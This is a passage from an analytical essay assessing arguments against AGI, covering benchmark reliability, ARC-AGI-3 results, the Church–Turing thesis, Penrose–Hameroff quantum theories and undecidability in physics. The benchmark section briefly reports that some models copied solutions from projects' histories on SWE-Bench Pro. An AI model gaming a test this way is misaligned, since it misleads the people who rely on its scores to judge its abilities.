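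The book states the assumption more openly than the essay does. It says that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to create a software emulation of "the human neurocognitive system", and that later chapters reject the alternatives. Rapaport objects that this equates the brain with intelligence. Whether intelligence requires a brain is one of the questions AI research is trying to answer.

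In the essay, Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, because diseases and drugs that disturb only part of the brain can do so much harm. That is good evidence that a human brain needs its parts, but not that everything intelligent needs similar parts. Similarly, a petrol car stops if you remove its fuel pump, but an electric car runs without one.

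Nobody has to write all of a computer's instructions, because training can produce them. This answers the possible reply that a brewer leaves the hard part to the yeast, whereas a computer does nothing unless somebody gives it exact instructions. Landgrebe and Smith know that training can do this, and describe large language models as "huge implicit models" that people obtain by optimisation. They object that such models are only partial, so the disagreement is about how complete a model has to be.

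### Whether the copy must be perfect

Rapaport's main complaint is that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. In the book, they write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that is to replace people in complex tasks. They also want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof can provide, which no human driver has. Rapaport would judge the cars by whether the total number of serious accidents goes down, even if computers cause some kinds of accident that people don't.

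He treats their examples from conversation in the same way. They expect machines to fail by asking a routine question when someone is crying out for help, or by missing a pun. People under pressure also respond badly to emergencies, and plenty of people miss puns.

Rapaport also asks whose brain an engineer is supposed to copy, since there is no generic human brain and people differ widely in ability. He thinks a machine only has to perform somewhere within the human range, by whatever method.

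He adds that leaving things out can be an advantage. Every model leaves out most of the detail in what it describes, and every thinker ignores most detail too, since anyone who attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act. In an example he takes from the physicist Frank Wilczek, a balloonist could in principle describe the hot air by the motion of each atom, but nearly all of that information would distract her from flying.

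Landgrebe and Smith replied that their argument never assumed perfection, and pointed out that Rapaport had used the word in some form 33 times. They said we can't model, at any level of exactness, even how a foraging parrot deals with a new situation. Their reply is partly fair, because their definition of AGI requires only a machine that copes about as well as people do. But their remarks about driving set a higher standard.

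Premise 3 is harder to defend without the demand for perfection. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models are partial models that get syntax mostly right. Once some partial models work, we can't tell from the brain's complexity how much better they can get.

The book's one argument that partial models must fail is that their results "deviate exponentially from reality". This happens with weather forecasts, where small errors grow until the forecast is useless. Such errors would matter if a machine had to predict exactly what a particular person will do. But two exact copies of a person, put in slightly different rooms, would soon say different things, and neither would be less intelligent for failing to match the other. A novelist can likewise write believable dialogue without being able to predict what her neighbours will say.

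### An impossibility without a proof

Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without giving a mathematical proof. In the book, they say "impossible" means that a solution can't be found "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and they give the halting problem as an example. But they offer nothing like the halting proof, since they derive no contradiction from supposing that somebody has modelled a complex system.

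Rapaport separates two claims that the book runs together:

- No known mathematical method can model complex systems.
- No mathematical method could ever model them.

Most of the book's evidence supports the claim that existing mathematics cannot model the brain, but its conclusion requires that no future mathematics could either. Landgrebe and Smith often hedge in a way that reveals this gap, for example by writing that "any existing form of mathematics" is unable to model the central nervous system. They argue that the advance needed would have to be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He compares the argument to saying that only a ladder could get us to the moon, and that no ladder could be long enough.

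Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. But a perpetual motion machine would break the laws of thermodynamics, and a thinking machine need not, because brains think while obeying those laws. Landgrebe and Smith believe that thermodynamics limits what we can describe mathematically, but in the essay they say only that they "do not think" the human mind can create mathematics that would capture a complex system as a whole. This is a prediction about future mathematicians that may be right but has not been proved.

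Landgrebe and Smith could drop the word "mathematically" and still maintain that nobody will ever build an AGI. Rapaport's demand for a proof would then be too strict, and we would have to look at what machines do. Landgrebe and Smith make a prediction about this.

### What the benchmarks measure

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests whose material is constantly renewed and kept out of the training data. Their reason is that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Taken literally, their claim is already false, because a language model will write a limerick about a walrus who audits lighthouses if you ask for one, although probably nobody has asked for that before. They must mean situations that are new in some deeper way.

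They think a 2025 study of "reasoning models", which write out their working before they answer, already shows the failure. Researchers at Apple gave the models puzzles of increasing size, and the models failed completely beyond a certain size. But one of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, which appears in many textbooks, so failing at long versions of it shows a difficulty with length rather than novelty.

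Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case against the tests that AI companies use to advertise their models. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems from real software projects. The best models scored nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller version that people had checked. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described this version as increasingly contaminated, meaning that the problems or their solutions had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct programs. Contamination inflates scores, while such tests lower them.

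Other tests have similar problems. When researchers hid wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess the missing text, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Landgrebe and Smith see these problems as a case of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They claim only that the scores are weak evidence of general intelligence, not that bad benchmarks prove AGI impossible.

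Landgrebe and Smith cite SWE-bench Pro, whose makers tried to limit contamination, to show how far scores can fall on fresher material. Leading models at first scored about 23% on it, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn that the Pro problems are also longer and harder. But the 23% was out of date by the time their essay came out in October 2026. That July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

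OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. Some problems had tests that rejected correct programs or checked for things the instructions never mentioned, while others had tests so loose that incomplete programs passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that found 15–24% of the problems unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

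If 30% of the problems are broken, the worst case for the newer models is that they passed all of those and the first models passed none. In that case, the first models solved 23.3 of every 70 sound problems, or a third, and the newer ones solved at least 50.3, or 72%. So broken problems can't account for most of the rise. Copying and contamination might account for some of it, but nobody knows how much.

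### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the kind of test that Landgrebe and Smith ask for. It consists of small games without instructions, so players must work out by experiment what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many moves a player needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, doesn't publish the games it uses for the main scores.

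The best AI model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026. The record was 7.8% when Claude Opus 5 beat it in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7%. In December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

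The scores for Astra and Fable 5.2 come from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only its written notes from one move to the next. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. OpenAI had already reported a large gain for an earlier model from a similar change in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

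The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. The Provider Adapter may be fairer for comparing models with people, because the people who took the test kept their memories. On 96% of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter needed fewer moves than the median person who finished the level. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, whom it had not chosen for their skill at puzzles.

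ARC Prize also describes an experiment in which Astra could write and run its own programs while it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. The engineers had not supplied a model of the game, and they had no adequate model of a human player's brain. Astra used general methods from its training to model a situation that was new to it.

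The games are not entirely new. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* mentions that people and programs had played over a million games, so companies had many chances to learn what the puzzles are like. Goodhart's law may explain part of the rise. Faisal reports that the foundation plans a new test for early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas.

High scores can also mislead us about how a machine gets its answers. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans was responding to small movements that his questioners made without realising it, and he failed when nobody in sight knew the answer.

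Landgrebe and Smith could better reply that the games are logic systems. Each game has fixed rules and a fixed goal, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect. ARC Prize says that the test does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that it isn't claiming Astra is an AGI. So the scores are strong evidence against the claim that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they can't cope with a world whose rules keep changing.

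But if all of nature is complex, as Landgrebe and Smith believe, then any machine that works outdoors already copes with a complex system to some extent. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, deal with pedestrians, cyclists and the weather. They still need some human help, but the argument from complexity gives us no way to work out how much they will always need.

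## Whether brains do anything that no computer could

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that anyone could write down the equations for a brain, but they accept that a computer could work through them if someone did. Roger Penrose makes the stronger claim that brains carry out a process no Turing machine can reproduce. He is claiming more than anyone knows, and so are the many people who think that Church and Turing ruled out such a process in the 1930s.

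### What the Church–Turing thesis leaves open

Searle denied that computers understand anything, but even he wrote in 1992 that, given Church's thesis, it "follows trivially" that a digital computer can simulate a brain. Jack Copeland, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the thesis, quotes this as an example of a common misreading. Church and Turing made a claim about what people can calculate by rote with pencil and paper. It is a question about physics whether a brain, or any other physical object, does something that nobody could calculate that way.

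Church's definition, Turing's and several others all pick out the same functions. This agreement is good evidence about what a clerk can do, because these logicians were trying to capture exactly that. People who misread the thesis sometimes cite the agreement as evidence about other physical processes, which it is not, because the logicians were not trying to describe them.

Logic alone doesn't limit machines to what a clerk can do either. Imagine a machine that takes a minute for its first step, half a minute for its second, a quarter of a minute for its third, and so on. It finishes infinitely many steps within two minutes. To find out whether a program halts, it writes 0 on a square, then runs the program, changing the 0 to 1 only if the program halts. After two minutes the square shows the right answer. Turing's proof doesn't rule this machine out, because the proof covers only machines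 that never finish infinitely many steps. If nobody can build one, it is because the laws of nature prevent it.

Turing didn't think he had settled whether a computer could simulate a brain. In his 1951 radio talk, he suggested that quantum mechanics might make this impossible, as Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018) point out in *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues in *Computationalism Church Turing Thesis Church Turing Fallacy* that the Church-Turing thesis doesn't support the view that inner computations explain our mental abilities. He treats that view as a hypothesis for scientists to test.

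### Deutsch's principle

In 1985 the Oxford physicist David Deutsch proposed a physical principle that would do what people want from the Church–Turing thesis. He claimed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". He had a quantum computer in mind, because many physical quantities vary continuously and a Turing machine, which moves in separate steps, can't copy them perfectly. Philosophers now often discuss a weaker version, in which an ordinary computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as we like. The argument from this version to machine intelligence is short:

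1. A brain is a finite physical system.
2. A computer with enough time and memory can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as we like.
3. So a computer can simulate a brain as accurately as we like.
4. An accurate enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the brain does.
5. So a computer can behave intelligently.

Deutsch drew this conclusion in an essay posted by the Oxford Martin School (2012). He wrote that artificial general intelligence "must be possible", although he thought the field had made no progress in sixty years. These views are consistent because his argument doesn't include a method for writing the program.

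Landgrebe and Smith object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture and not a theorem. They are right, and the objection bears directly on what is possible in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls even the weaker version an open question. They also say that modern physics doesn't support the principle, because its models are incomplete and mostly fit idealised settings. These gaps leave the principle untested in many cases, but they aren't evidence that it is false.

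A proof published in 1980 by Robin Gandy, Turing's PhD student, gives the principle some support. It shows that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a mechanical device does if the device works in discrete, deterministic steps and there is a limit to how small its parts are and how fast signals travel between them. The voltages in a brain vary continuously, so the proof as it stands doesn't cover brains. Copeland and colleagues argue that there could be exceptions even among discrete devices, though the most realistic design they discuss requires a huge rotating black hole.

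Another objection is that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state of a brain and of everything around it that affects it. Landgrebe and Smith estimate that a brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. This objection would rule out building an intelligent machine by measuring every particle in somebody's head. But it only concerns what is practical, because a program can exist even if nobody can find out which one it is.

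Their remaining objection is that even an exact simulation of a brain couldn't forecast an open world. This matters to anyone who wants forecasts, but the argument above doesn't require any. A simulated pocket calculator only has to respond correctly to the keys you press, which it can't predict. Likewise, a simulated brain connected to cameras and microphones would only have to respond to their input.

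### The universal approximation theorem

Some people who believe in neural networks rely on a mathematical theorem instead of a physical principle. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that networks with a single layer of units between input and output are universal approximators. This means that for any continuous function on a limited range of inputs, some network of this kind stays within any chosen margin of error over the whole range. If intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from inputs to outputs, some such network can approximate it as closely as we like.

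For example, ten units like FaceNet's, which replace any negative total with 0, can approximate the squares of numbers between 0 and 1. Their combined output is a line of ten straight pieces that meets the true curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and is never off by more than 0.0025. With a hundred units, the largest error falls to 0.000025.

But we can easily choose the weights for this network only because we already know how to square a number. Training has to find the weights from examples, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. A network that deciphers a good cipher also exists, but nobody expects training to find it. The difficulty of finding such networks is a practical limit, though it can be severe.

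The theorem also covers only the chosen range. If we give the ten-unit network the number 2, it continues its last straight piece and outputs 2.9 instead of 4. Landgrebe and Smith emphasise this restriction because they think the range of situations people face keeps shifting. They add that the theorem requires a fixed function to approximate, while people's responses change. We can partly handle this by treating a person's past as part of the input, since someone may answer the same question differently after a bad night. But the range of inputs then becomes enormous, and the theorem doesn't help us find the network.

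They conclude from the theorem that what networks can represent is not the bottleneck, which seems right. But the theorem doesn't show that brains are computable, because it also applies, for any fixed margin of error, to some continuous functions that no Turing machine can compute to unlimited accuracy.

### What quantum computing adds

Even if the brain were an ordinary quantum computer, it could not compute anything that a Turing machine can't, because a clerk could work out its steps.

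A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, has one number for the outcome 0 and another for the outcome 1. Squaring these numbers gives the probability of each outcome. Suppose they start as 1 and 0, so that the outcome is certain to be 0. A standard operation replaces any pair a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. After one such operation, both numbers are about 0.71, and each outcome has a probability of one half. After a second, the numbers are 1 and 0 again, so the outcome is certain to be 0. Tossing a coin twice, by contrast, never makes it certain to land heads. Quantum computers get their advantage from effects like this one, but a person can work out this example with pencil and paper.

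Simulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one can take a huge amount of arithmetic. Describing the state of n qubits may take 2ⁿ numbers, so 50 qubits may need more than a million billion, and 300 may need more than there are atoms in the observable universe. For some problems, such as factoring very large numbers, a quantum computer could be much faster than any known method on an ordinary one. Even so, a Turing machine with unlimited time and tape can compute every function that a quantum computer can. If brains turned out to be quantum computers, ordinary computers might be too slow to simulate them in practice, but engineers could build quantum computers too.

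Quantum physics goes beyond Turing machines in one rather uninteresting way. Clicker, the program that prints "stay" or "go" according to a Geiger counter, would almost certainly produce an endless sequence that no Turing machine could print by itself, because there are far more endless sequences than programs. But engineers can attach a Geiger counter to any computer, so an argument that brains do something no computer could has to rest on a brain process that is uncomputable and not merely random.

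### Quantum collapse in microtubules

Penrose has proposed such a process. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states. When somebody measures it, only one state remains, and according to the standard theory, chance determines which. Penrose thinks this collapse also happens without measurement, once the combined states differ enough in their gravity. He believes the outcome is then neither random nor something a program could calculate.

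The anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this might happen in the brain's microtubules. These are hollow tubes of the protein tubulin, about 25 billionths of a metre wide, that help cells keep their shape and move materials around. According to orchestrated objective reduction, the theory Penrose and Hameroff developed together, many tubulins enter a shared superposition, and each collapse produces a moment of conscious experience.

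The time before a collapse is a constant of nature divided by the gravitational energy of the superposition, so larger superpositions collapse sooner. *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that Penrose and Hameroff at first supposed that collapses occur every 25 thousandths of a second, to match a rhythm in the brain's electrical activity. About 20 billion tubulins, or a few thousand neurons' worth, would have to stay in superposition for that long. In 2014 Penrose and Hameroff switched to collapses after a ten-millionth of a second, which need about 10¹⁵ tubulins.

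Keeping so many proteins in superposition is hard because brains are warm and wet, and contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that superpositions in microtubules would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Supporters replied that he had assumed too large a distance between the combined states, and calculated 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds instead. Ma and Wang consider 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ seconds reasonable. They add that most of the experimental evidence comes from microtubules outside a living brain.

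None of this would explain why the outcome of a collapse should be uncomputable. Penrose's reason for thinking it is uncomputable is his argument that mathematicians know their own methods to be sound. Copeland and colleagues object that this argument, if it worked, would prove too much. If physicists discovered that brains contain a halting oracle, the same reasoning would show that people are not machines with that oracle either, and so on for each stronger oracle. Penrose noticed the problem and suggested that our powers might lie somewhere between a Turing machine's and a halting oracle's, but his reasoning would rule out machines with those powers too. It therefore can't support any particular theory of what the brain does.

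Copeland and colleagues still consider Penrose's claim about the brain a serious hypothesis that may even be compatible with current quantum mechanics, but they say there is "not a shred of empirical evidence" for it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classes his objection with those about the relation between a system's inputs and outputs. If that is right, there should be something people can do, not just feel, that no computer could, but nobody has found a clear example.

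### A drug that delays anaesthesia in rats

Some people cite experiments on anaesthesia as support for Penrose and Hameroff. Anaesthetic gases bind to microtubules, among many other things in the brain. If this binding helps cause unconsciousness, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay the gases' effect. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*.

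Researchers repeatedly placed eight male rats in a chamber with 4% isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas. They timed how long each rat took to become unable to get back onto its feet within 30 seconds of being turned on its back. After three to six sessions, they injected each rat with 0.75 milligrams of epothilone B, a cancer drug, per kilogram of body weight, then ran eight to eleven more sessions, two days apart. The people timing the rats didn't know which injections contained the drug.

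After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Seven of the eight rats had a longer average time than before. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.0016).

The main weakness is that every rat had its drug sessions after its control sessions. Rats can become tolerant to isoflurane, which would also make them take longer. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could account for at most about 40 of the 69 seconds, and some of their other estimates showed no tolerance. But in four rats that never received the drug, the average time rose by 69 seconds between the early and late sessions, though over a longer period of about 70 days. When they left out eight outlying measurements from the drug sessions, the confidence interval for the main result fell to 13 to 43 seconds. So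 tolerance may explain more of the result than they allow. A group of rats that received only dummy injections on the same schedule would have been a better check.

According to Ma and Wang, a study in mice with different drugs broadly replicated the effect. Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the rat experiment, writes in *Conscious active inference II* that the mouse study "dramatically confirmed" the idea. He also cites surgery patients who had taken similar drugs and were slightly resistant to anaesthesia. Ma and Wang want larger studies at independent laboratories, with methods and predictions registered in advance.

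Suppose these studies succeed. To conclude that our minds are uncomputable, we would need all of the following claims:

1. Isoflurane causes unconsciousness partly by acting on microtubules.
2. It does so by disturbing quantum states inside them.
3. Those quantum states are part of conscious thought.
4. What happens in them is something that no Turing machine could calculate.

The rat experiment is evidence for claim 1. Khan and colleagues prefer the quantum explanation, but they admit that isoflurane might hamper the transport of materials inside neurons, which could reduce signals between neurons. Even strong evidence for claims 2 and 3 would not support claim 4, because a Turing machine can calculate the effects of ordinary quantum mechanics. So consciousness might depend on what brains are made of, as Searle believed, without involving anything uncomputable.

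### Analogue processes and noise

Another way to go beyond Turing machines is to use quantities that vary continuously. The Church–Turing thesis covers algorithms for functions whose inputs can be listed, as the whole numbers can, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*. The possible values of a voltage can't all be put in a list.

A single exact value could contain an unlimited amount of information. If all programs are listed in order, there is a number between 0 and 1 whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. If a voltage had exactly this value, a device that could read any digit of it would solve the halting problem. In 1994 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that neural networks could compute functions that no Turing machine can, if their weights were exact real numbers.

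Noise prevents this in practice. A neuron's voltage varies over a range of about a tenth of a volt. To read each further binary digit, we must distinguish differences half as large, so the hundredth digit would require distinguishing voltages about 10⁻³¹ volts apart. Heat alone typically disturbs a cell's voltage by millionths of a volt. Averaging readings helps, but halving the error takes four times as many readings, so 50 more digits would take about 10³⁰ times as many. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that, with common kinds of noise, analogue networks are less powerful than Turing machines.

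Even without noise, something would have to set the voltage to the right value. No program could compute all of that value's digits, and evolution could have tested only finitely many.

Turing considered in 1950 whether the nervous system's continuity made it impossible for a digital computer to imitate. He compared it with the differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine that gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer asked for the value of pi could imitate the analyser by choosing randomly among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities. A questioner would find it very hard to tell the two apart. The computer doesn't need to copy the analogue machine's exact state, because the analogue machine's own answers are inexact.

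Noise is a strong reason to doubt that brains make use of infinitely precise quantities, but it doesn't prove that every continuous process is computable. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the standard wave equation can lead from a computable starting state to an uncomputable result. Nobody knows whether such a starting state could occur in nature, and there is no evidence that one occurs in a brain.

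### Undecidable questions about the universe

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that the whole universe goes beyond computation. If they are right, Deutsch's principle is false. Their argument is roughly this:

1. If a complete theory of physics were algorithmic, it would be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic.
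2. By Gödel's theorem, there would be true statements that this system couldn't prove.
3. Some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the detailed state of a black hole.
4. So the universe must contain something non-algorithmic that accounts for those facts.
5. A computer simulation is algorithmic and would leave them out, so the universe is not a simulation.

In *Provability vs. Execution*, a short reply written as an independent project, Redden (2025) objects that this confuses what a system can prove with what a computer can carry out. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. Three cells in a row turn into three in a column, then back into a row, for ever.

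Much larger patterns can work as universal Turing machines, so no program can tell, for every pattern, whether it will ever settle down. A laptop can still play the game, because it only has to count neighbours to find the next step. Similarly, a computer could simulate a universe without being able to answer every question about its future. To show that no computer could simulate ours, Faizal and colleagues would need to find a physical process whose next state depends on an uncomputable answer.

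Copeland and colleagues had already separated the claim that a computer can simulate every physical system from the stronger claim that it can calculate every aspect of every system's behaviour. The stronger claim is doubtful. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can determine, for all of the models of materials they considered, whether there is a gap between the lowest energy level and the next, though the models were artificial. Faizal and colleagues cite this and similar results as support, but these don't show that a computer couldn't simulate a material step by step.

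A simulation can run without a theory that explains every truth, including truths about the endless future, though a defender could reasonably say that a theory of everything ought to explain them all.

The paper also misstates a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Faizal and colleagues write that a formal system can't decide any statement whose complexity, roughly the length of the shortest program that prints it, exceeds a certain limit. But if n is a random number with a trillion digits, the statement "n = n" is extremely complex and has a one-line proof. Chaitin proved that a formal system can't prove that a particular number is more complex than a certain limit.

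Redden is right about the main point, but he seems to give the Church–Turing thesis as the reason nobody has shown that machines more powerful than Turing's are physically possible. That is a mistake, because the thesis doesn't rule them out. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, instead relies openly on a physical version of the thesis. Faizal and colleagues deny that version, so anyone who uses it to answer them needs independent evidence for it.

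Their paper also cannot provide independent support for Penrose, because they cite his and Lucas's arguments to show that non-algorithmic understanding can reach truths beyond formal proof.
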